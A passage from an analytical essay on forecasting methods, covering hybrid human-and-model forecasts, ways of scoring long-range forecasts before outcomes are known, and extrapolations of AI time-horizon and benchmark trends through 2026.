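Correcting the manufacturers' upward adjustments only brought the error back to about that of the computer's forecast alone. Their downward adjustments were valuable and needed almost no correction. Most of the harm came from large upward adjustments. Removing the smallest adjustments didn't help, even though they were often wrong, because they could do little damage.

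An organiser could fit the same equation to forecasts from an AI panel that sees a trend line before answering. If λ₁ were 1 and λ₂ were 0.4, the best forecast would keep 40% of the panel's departure from the line. But even with thousands of outcomes from these companies, the right correction differed between companies and between upward and downward adjustments.

### When an epidemic changes course

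COVID-19 forecasts are a better test of judgment in unfamiliar conditions. From October 2020 to March 2021, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from a small crowd, typically six people at a time (*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, 2022). They compared the crowd with two models of their own and with an ensemble, the median of about five models from other research groups. The table shows each method's error two weeks ahead as a multiple of the ensemble's. The error score penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome.

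| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that continues the current growth | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that calculates deaths from reported cases | – | 1.22 |

The crowd did best at forecasting cases. German cases began to fall in November, after the government had announced a partial lockdown and restricted testing. No method predicted this change, and the growth model overshot the most. The crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) offers a likely explanation: people can take into account a measure that is just being introduced, while a model based on past cases can't.

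Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can calculate many of next week's deaths from cases already reported. The crowd could see the same case numbers but used them less well. It was also overconfident about cases. Its 90% ranges contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead.

Adding the crowd and the growth model to the ensemble reduced its error by 10% for cases two weeks ahead, but slightly increased its error for deaths. The model that calculated deaths from cases was less accurate than the ensemble, yet adding it would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every horizon, presumably because it made different mistakes. This benefit mostly disappeared when Bosse and colleagues combined the forecasts using the mean instead of the median.

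The same group then tried a closer combination in Britain, described in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024). Over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021, participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, or forecast the reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects), which a model then converted into cases and deaths. This division of labour seems sensible, since people judge how behaviour will change and the model accounts for delays and does the arithmetic.

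The combined method worked tolerably for cases, with an error 1.2 times that of a European ensemble two weeks ahead. For deaths its error was 2.1 times the ensemble's, while the direct forecasts did slightly better than the ensemble. The model assumed that the share of reported cases ending in death would stay the same over the next four weeks, but vaccination, a new variant and a younger mix of patients were changing it. Participants could not adjust this assumption or see the death forecasts it produced, so they had no chance to notice the problem.

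The ranking of the methods also depended on the scale used for scoring. The reproduction-number forecasts of cases scored 20% worse than the ensemble on the ordinary scale but 7% better on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors in proportion to the outcome. These forecasts tended to be too high, which greatly worsens scores on the ordinary scale when cases peak. Forecasts of time horizons that double every few months would raise the same problem, so an organiser should choose the scale before seeing the results.

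*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States from 46 models with those of nearly 400 people on two public platforms. The people answered six monthly surveys, each with one question about national cases and one about deaths. With equal weights, adding the human forecasts to the models improved predictions of cases but not of deaths. Weights based on past accuracy sometimes did better than equal weights, but not always.

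Such weights had little chance of working. Even in the last survey, McAndrew and colleagues had only ten earlier outcomes for weighting dozens of forecasters. People had also skipped 71% of the forecasts they could have made by the deadline, while 34% of the models' forecasts were missing, so many answers had to be estimated. The team tried two rules for whom to include and five ways of estimating the missing answers. That gave them more methods than outcomes of each kind, so one method was likely to look good by luck, and they rightly call the work exploratory.

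### Ice sheets and missing mechanisms

Forecasts of sea-level rise are closer to long-range forecasts of AI, because nobody can check them for decades and the most important process may be one nobody has yet observed. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) returns to the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation, which used Cooke's classical model. At two workshops, glaciologists estimated the contributions of snowfall, surface melting and ice flow into the sea under two levels of warming. The pooled 95% quantile for the total rise by 2100 exceeded two metres, more than twice the upper value that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave in 2013.

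The experts also judged whether extremes would occur together. For example, they estimated how likely surface run-off from Greenland would be to exceed its 95% quantile if the flow of ice exceeded its own. The probability is 5% if the two are unrelated, but it could be much higher. A common statistical shortcut is to treat extremes as unrelated even when ordinary values move together. Kurowicka and colleagues found that allowing for the connection made very large rises in sea level more likely. Anyone who builds an AI forecast from separate estimates of chips, investment and algorithms has to make the same kind of judgment.

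Physical models can disagree by even more. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet Model* uses a model fitted to observations to estimate that Antarctica will add a median of 7 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 90% range from −1 to 29 cm. Several earlier expert assessments gave similar figures. But a 2016 model by DeConto and Pollard, which allows tall ice cliffs to collapse, gave an average of 64 or 105 cm, depending on the sea level assumed for a warm period millions of years ago. Even the lower figure is more than twice the top of the first model's range. That range reflects only uncertainty about the mechanisms the model includes, and cliff collapse is not one of them. An AI trend line has the same weakness if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

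Experts can supply what a model leaves out, but then the result may rest almost entirely on their judgment. In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses*, researchers tuned a model until its results matched expert assessments. Its 90% range for Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 2100 was 14 to 55 cm. Adding modern measurements and evidence from past climates only narrowed the range to 15 to 55 cm. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts, model and data are consistent, but it also means the data could hardly have corrected a mistake by the experts. The result also depended considerably on which curve the researchers fitted to the experts' ranges, especially for extreme outcomes.

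More research doesn't always bring forecasts closer together either. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that sea-level assessments have diverged in recent decades as scientists have learned more about ice. It also warns that experts are hard to calibrate when they judge something that has never happened, such as the collapse of those cliffs.

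### Finding the fault in a hybrid

An organiser can diagnose most of these failures only by separately recording the model's forecast, each person's answers before and after seeing it, the reason for any change, and the weights. Fildes and colleagues found that three of the four companies' systems let staff record reasons, but staff used the feature so rarely that they couldn't explain their past adjustments.

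| Failure | Sign in the record | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Small, needless adjustments | Small changes go in the right direction about half the time | Require a specific reason for each change |
| Wishful adjustments | Changes in the hoped-for direction overshoot more than changes in the other | Correct the two directions separately |
| Anchoring on a wrong model | People move in the right direction but not far enough, and a no-change forecast may beat both | Collect answers before showing the model |
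| Ignoring a good model | The model alone beats the people who saw it | Give the model a fixed weight in the pool |
| A change missing from the model | The model's errors begin to fall on one side, and people adapt first | Let people change the affected assumption |
| Weights fitted to too few outcomes | Weights swing when one question is removed, and do worse than equal weights on new questions | Return to equal or fixed weights |

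Different failures can produce the same error, so the final forecast alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose a panel's forecasts of an AI benchmark are too low for two years. If a trend line fitted at the time was about right, the panel ignored a good model. If the line was also too low and the panel's first answers were higher, the panel probably anchored on a bad model. If the line and the first answers were all too low, progress may have sped up unexpectedly, and weighting the two sources differently would not have fixed the forecast.

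## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

An organiser can diagnose a failed forecast only after the outcome is known, which for a 2036 forecast is ten years away. Until then, the organiser can look for early signs, score the forecasters against each other, test the model on past data, or test forecasters in a simulated world. All of these methods assume that some people can forecast decades ahead. A few very old forecasts have now reached their target dates, so organisers can use them to check that assumption.

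### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, score forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries, such as Pakistan and Brazil, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. They spent about a minute on each country. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better). The base-rate column shows the score from assigning every country a probability equal to how often the event actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

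| Subject | Years ahead | Events that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but the nuclear experts' 25-year forecasts still had half the error of the base rate. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Border experts did no better than other people, and their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The 25-year nuclear score for everyone together was 0.07, the figure Sempere doubted. Giving every one of these questions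 the same probability would have scored 0.10, so the 0.07 reflects some skill.

The evidence is thin, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. The significance test counts each country three times, once for each period, although the three answers are closely related. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. AI capabilities change much faster, so the results show that long-range skill is possible, but not that anyone has it for AI.

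The old forecasts also suggest a check that an organiser can make on the day the answers arrive. If an event has the same probability *f* in every five-year period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If the yearly chance of an event stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later answers by less than this. The nuclear experts, who were the most accurate, came closest to the increase that a constant chance implies. The yearly chance of an AI milestone probably won't stay constant, but a panellist who gives 10% by 2031 and 12% by 2051 should be able to explain why the increase is so small.

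### Early signs

An early sign is a question that resolves soon and whose answer should change the forecast of a later outcome. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. If the regime survives, the first person should move to 90% and the second to 20%. Asking both about its survival would therefore reveal a disagreement that can't be seen in their identical forecasts.

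To use an early sign, the organiser asks panellists how likely the sign is to appear if the long-run outcome will happen (*a*) and if it won't (*b*). Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of the outcome by *a*/*b* if the sign appears and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) if it doesn't. In an example with invented numbers, a panel gives a 20% chance that AI will do most paid software work by 2036, and considers three possible signs for 2028.

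| Sign | *a* | *b* | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new record on a coding benchmark | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% | 0.158 |
| Large software firms halve their hiring of programmers | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% | 0.132 |
| A large software firm employs no programmers | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% | 0.152 |

If the 20% forecast is calibrated, its expected Brier score is 0.160. Checking for the second sign lowers that expected score the most. The third sign would move the forecast further if it appeared, but it probably won't, and its absence would barely change the forecast.

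The method's weak point is that *a* and *b* are untested judgments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive", and there was no link in the 2022 tournament between short-run accuracy and long-run views on risk. Panellists can also explain away an unwelcome sign, so the organiser should record *a* and *b* before the sign resolves. Companies may aim for the sign, as they do with benchmarks. If that raised *b* in the second row from 15% to 45%, the sign would raise the forecast only from 20% to 25%. Related signs also cause double counting. Two independent signs, each with the second row's original *a* and *b*, would raise the forecast from 20% to 80%, but if they always appear together, it should rise only to 50%.

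### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful work on the 2036 forecast itself, which early signs don't do. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer becomes the natural one to converge on, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

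Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can agree on one that took little or no work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable.

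The theory also assumes that each person's evidence is centred on the truth. Let *t* be a forecaster's own best estimate, *g* the answer they expect from the others, α how much they care about the truth and π the size of the prize. In the model of Karger and colleagues, the best answer for the forecaster is

(α*t* + π*g*) / (α + π).

When the evidence has no shared bias, *t* and *g* are equal and the forecaster answers honestly. They differ if, for example, a forecaster thinks AI will assist with 40% of work hours in 2036 (*t*) but expects the other group to say 20% (*g*). If the truth and the prize matter equally to the forecaster (α = π), they should answer 30%. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, they should answer 22%. A bigger prize encourages forecasters to work harder, but also to move their answers closer to what they expect the other group to say.

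Private information raises the same problem. Karger and colleagues reply that a large group will probably find it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it rises to 61%, and outsiders may have no chance of learning about an unreleased AI model. An employee who has used one would score better by ignoring what they learned. Friends in different groups could also agree on an answer, so Karger and colleagues recommend using more than two teams and keeping them anonymous.

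To test rewarding people for matching other forecasters, researchers asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly offered participants prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching superforecasters, or prizes awarded by lottery. The median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a standardised scale where lower is better. Matching superforecasters therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly, though it did slightly worse when the score covered all five quantiles. But the superforecasters were themselves competing for prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, so *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which a good outside estimate stands in for the truth. On a question about 2036, the group being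 matched would not have that incentive to predict the real outcome.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the full method with two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings, but gave weaker support to the teams' top-ranked single policy, a stay-at-home order. The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The pooled median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

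### Peer prediction and the truth serum

Reciprocal scoring is a kind of peer prediction, which scores people's answers against those of other people. A simpler kind rewards two people for agreeing. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen's result that this draws out only what is common knowledge between them, so it discourages the unusual insight that an organiser most wants.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Everyone answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. If *x* is the actual share for someone's answer and *y* is the geometric average of the predicted shares, that person earns

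ln(*x*/*y*).

Suppose 30% of a panel say that AI will do most paid software work by 2036, but panelists had predicted, on average, that 20% would say so. Each panelist who gave that answer scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and each of the others scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. A second score is higher for panelists who predicted the share giving each answer more accurately.

This encourages honesty because people usually treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view expects it to be more common than its opponents do, and so expects the average prediction for it to be too low. The argument holds only if the group is large and its members start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have learned. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made online surveys more honest. Honest answers can still be wrong, however, and a bloc of panellists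 can cheat by agreeing to give one answer while predicting that almost nobody will give it. A standing panel that publishes its results also gradually removes the surprise on which the score depends. LEAP's question about how panellists would vote in 2030 was different because it asked people to predict a future verdict rather than each other's present answers.

The easiest score to calculate is the squared distance between a forecaster's probability and everyone else's pooled forecast. If the pooled forecast's errors average zero and are unrelated to the forecaster's own, this score ranks people correctly on average, because the pool's error adds the same amount to everyone's score. But if the true probability is 40% and the pooled forecast is 10%, a forecaster who says 12% scores much better than one who says 35%. Anyone who can guess the pooled forecast can also score well by copying it.

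### When everyone shares the error

All of these scores can reward agreement on a wrong answer. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. If one participant had believed the chance was 50%, a prize for matching the superforecasters would have paid that person most for answering 2.3%. The event happened, so the honest forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and the matching one has a worse score of 0.95.

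The tournament asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand both sides of the argument may end up less worried, but the result could also arise because people with common views can predict others well just by assuming that others agree with them.

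Karger and colleagues reply that predicting other people's bias no longer improves a forecaster's score when those people have strong records. This reply is weaker for AI, where forecasters with excellent records in other areas have repeatedly made forecasts that were too low. Karger and colleagues also describe a variant by Scoblic and colleagues in which forecasters predict the answers of several rival schools of thought. This prevents one consensus from being treated as the truth, though it doesn't show which school is right.

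The truth serum is a partial remedy. If an informed minority knows that most people disagree with it, while the majority doesn't realise that the minority exists, the minority's answer will be more common than the panel predicted. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more common than predicted, instead of the majority's answer. This helps only if somebody on the panel already knows better.

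An organiser can ask each panellist for two numbers, their own forecast and a prediction of the others' forecasts, and attach the prize only to the second. Panellists then don't have to change their own forecasts to win. Including some questions that will soon resolve also gives them a reason to be accurate. Peer scores are reasonable for finding careless answers, but they are a poor basis for weighting experts on AI because they would reduce the influence of people who disagree with the panel.

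### Testing the model on the past

A statistical model is easier to test because an organiser can refit it without the later data. In a backtest, the organiser fits the model to the data available at an earlier date, forecasts a period that has since ended, and checks whether the outcome fell inside the forecast interval. The organiser then repeats the test from later dates and counts how often the intervals contained the outcome.

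One test of METR's time-horizon trend starts from the five-hour record of January 2026. A seven-month doubling time implied about 5.5 hours a month later. Claude Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, almost eight months ahead of the trend, but its 95% interval began at 5.3 hours, so the measurement was too imprecise to rule out the forecast. A backtest has to allow for errors in measuring the outcome as well as errors in the forecast.

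Even with ten tests, a model whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still pass nine or ten of them about 15% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the test periods overlap. METR's series starts in 2019, and if the first two years are used to fit the curve, the rest contains only about three separate two-year periods. Starting a new test each month gives dozens of results but hardly more evidence, because the tests share most of the same data.

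Hindsight can also enter a backtest through the choice of model or data. An analyst who tries ten curves and backtests the one that fits best has already used the outcomes that the test is meant to predict. METR measured older AI systems retrospectively, so a test that starts in 2022 uses a measure that no forecaster had then. It helps to record the form of the curve before running the test and to use each data series as it stood at the test's start date, without later revisions.

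Backtesting doesn't work properly with people, because they can't forget what happened. Language models have a similar problem. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's parameters may store past outcomes and that competition organisers can't rely on its stated training cutoff. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* limits its tests to models whose training data end before October 2025. The test described in Epoch AI's *BTF 3* also makes AI systems search a frozen copy of the web, since an ordinary search limited by date can still return later information. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. For a hybrid, the only clean backtest uses human forecasts recorded at the time, which is a good reason for panels to keep every answer.

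Researchers can also hide what the data are about. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models unlabelled numbers from 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine. Two weeks ahead, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. At 20 weeks the correlation was −0.41. In artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, it was −0.62, but when growth was linear it was 0.61. The more capable models recognised exponential growth and raised their upper quantiles to follow it, which greatly worsened their scores when growth stopped. Given data from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, one model wrote that a currency reform might end it, but still continued the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. AI time horizons are also growing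 exponentially, and the experts disagree about whether that trend will break.

The measles data also show why a backtest should report an average score as well as the share of intervals that contained the outcome. Lee and colleagues found that, 20 weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes were above the models' 75% quantiles, when only 25% should have been. So the models were usually too low, even though Merrill and colleagues found that high upper quantiles caused the greatest losses. Both can be true if the overshoots were rarer but much larger.

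### Replaying a simulated world

Tetlock and colleagues note that the nuclear experts, who had given a lower chance of nuclear war than the non-experts, would have lost their lead on that question if a war had broken out by 2022. Because history happens only once, nobody can tell whether the experts judged the risk well or were lucky. A simulated world, however, can be run repeatedly from the same point.

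The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench-Sim uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers run a game to turn 60, save it, and give forecasters a written report on its state. They then continue the saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilisation loses a city in 300 of the continuations, they take 30% as the true probability and give a forecast *f* a score of (*f* − 0.3)². Luck hardly affects the score because it is based on all 1,000 continuations rather than a single outcome.

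Replays can also separate conditional forecasts from causal ones. Serious AI accidents may be more common in a world that passes a strict AI law, because accidents lead to laws. A conditional forecast of accidents given the law could therefore be high even if the law prevents many of them. A policymaker wants the causal forecast, which compares the same world with and without the law. Alexander reports that combining conditional forecasts for every possible set of relevant circumstances could approximate it. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 sets, so the method is practical only for AI forecasters, and nobody has studied how well it works.

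In *Freeciv*, researchers can test a conditional forecast by counting only the continuations in which the condition occurred. To test a causal forecast, they change one thing in the saved game and run it again. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in the first version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine AI models tested forecast the altered games better when told about the change. This was a demonstration with only two kinds of change.

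The larger November version tested conditional forecasts on 24 models. After learning a fact about the game's future, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction in 86% to 94% of the cases where the fact mattered. But they moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the earlier ones. None beat a simple base rate from other games. To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues used an epidemic simulator and asked how many people would catch a disease after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 beat a textbook epidemic equation that used only the written report, which is a good reason to give AI forecasters a statistical model to work with.

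Simulations also produce many rare events. Lee and colleagues asked models about events in a city-building game. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. This bias varied with how the researchers asked the question, as it does with people.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to the real world. *Freeciv*'s civilisations follow fixed rules, and the report leaves out part of the game's state, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't get a perfect score. The models' rankings in the simulations correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus' ranking of AI forecasters but at only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. Once Lee and colleagues adjusted for the models' general capability, none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. There is also almost no comparison with humans yet. In a pilot with ten people, the average forecast was no better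 than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

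## Forecasting when an AI capability will arrive

Forecasting when an AI capability will arrive requires choosing a measure of progress, setting a threshold on it, and estimating how fast AI systems will reach it. Most forecasters estimate the pace by extending a curve fitted to past scores. Some instead build a causal model that derives the pace from computing power, better algorithms and the automation of AI research.

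### Fitting a line to time horizons

METR's trend line has the formula

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *h*₀ is the time horizon now, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. The time needed to reach a target *H* is therefore *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀).

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Later estimates depend on where the fit begins. In January 2026 METR (2026) refitted the trend with a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days for models since 2023. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. The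 last column of the table starts from the record 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026.

| Fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.4 hours |
| METR, whole period | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 3.7 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 3.9 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 5.6 hours |
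| METR, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 5.8 hours |
| *METR Time Horizons*, recent | 110 days | 10 times | 7.5 hours |

Fitting a trend line from a later starting date reveals a change in slope sooner but leaves fewer AI models to fit it to. When METR first suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months, it had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total budget. It took human judgment to identify this sensible reason for doubting that the trend will continue.

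METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. METR treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known, but it measured the times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of reaching a fixed threshold by five to eight months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

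Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The record 80% time horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, within the flat range. Some of its earlier growth was therefore relatively easy, and a line fitted to that period could make later growth look too easy.

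The most recent data points are also the least certain. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours, but by March Cotra guessed more than 100 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra also doubts that the measure still works for tasks that long. A month-long project usually breaks down into shorter pieces, so a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects.

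Capabilities appear to reach real work later than they reach benchmarks. Naam's ratio of 133 between the benchmark and OpenAI's internal work falls to 33 when both figures describe the same models. The corresponding ratio for Google is 41. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, capabilities would reach real work 20 to 35 months after they reached the benchmark, assuming a doubling time of four to seven months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay, but Naam's comparison for OpenAI covers only June to October.

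### Single benchmarks and merged indexes

An exponential is no use for a test score, which can't exceed 100%. The usual choice is an S-curve,

*s*(*t*) = *c* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *c* is the highest possible score, *m* is the date when systems reach half of it and *k* sets the steepness. If *c* is 100%, the log-odds of the score rise by *k* every year.

Extrapolating a logistic curve can badly underestimate progress, as it did on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 24% at the start of 2025 to about 40% at the end, which gives a growth rate *k* of 0.75 per year. Continuing that curve gives 53% for September 2026. The actual score was 94%, so *k* must have been about six times as large in 2026.

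S-curves also become uninformative near the top. In log-odds, a rise from 94% to 97% is about as large as one from 24% to 40%, but a few faulty questions could hide it.

A merged index avoids the ceiling by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through the models that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

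1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

The forecaster then fits a straight line to the best *C* over time. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best *C* had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, or about four months of progress at that rate. However, the units have no meaning outside the index, and the two highest-scoring models both fell short of the employee standard in Hong's test on real work.

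A one-off jump in AI capabilities is hard to distinguish from a change in slope. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR dates the doubling of Anthropic's pace to October 2025 and thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR rejects a jump with no change in slope. If the old slope was 14 points a year, the next year would bring 28 points on METR's reading and 23 on dprkay's. With so few models, choosing between the two readings is partly a matter of judgment.

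### The panel and the trend in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's eighth wave, experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. A seven-month doubling time also gives 3.4 hours, while a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours.

An organiser has to turn both the trend and the panel's forecasts into distributions before combining them. For the trend, the organiser treats the number of doublings by the end of the year as a bell curve, with the two doubling times setting its 10% and 90% points, then adds a standard deviation of half a doubling for measurement error and the uneven timing of new models. For the experts, the organiser assumes a curve of the same width around 3.4 hours, though their real spread could be wider or narrower.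 The table combines the two distributions in a linear pool with equal weights.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | 80% range | Chance of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend from 20 April | 4.7 hours | 2.7–8.1 hours | 10% |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2.0–5.8 hours | 2% |
| Linear pool | 4.0 hours | 2.2–7.1 hours | 6% |
| Trend restarted on 8 May | 9.0 hours | 5.3–15.2 hours | 61% |

The last row updates the calculation 18 days later, when METR published 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. This one result raised the chance of reaching eight hours from 10% to 61%. That is probably an overreaction, since a record is the highest of several noisy measurements and so tends to be too high. But the old starting value was also out of date. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and often takes longer to publish, so the official record lags behind the best system.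 An organiser should ask what evaluators are currently testing before using the record as a starting point.

We can compare these forecasts with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, from which Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week. If that is a 50% time horizon, the ratio between the spring's 50% and 80% records puts the 80% time horizon at about five hours. The ratio was smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives it a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio that would put the November 80% figure at 7.3 hours.

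On either figure, the trend's median of 4.7 hours was too low, the pool's was lower still, and the experts' was the lowest. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, looks good. If the working week is already an 80% time horizon, every forecast was far too low, including any that used a four-month doubling time. Either way, adding the panel to the trend made the forecast less accurate. This is only one question, but a fixed, equal weight handles such cases badly, where the trend is too slow and the panel is even slower.

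### How a difference in slope becomes years

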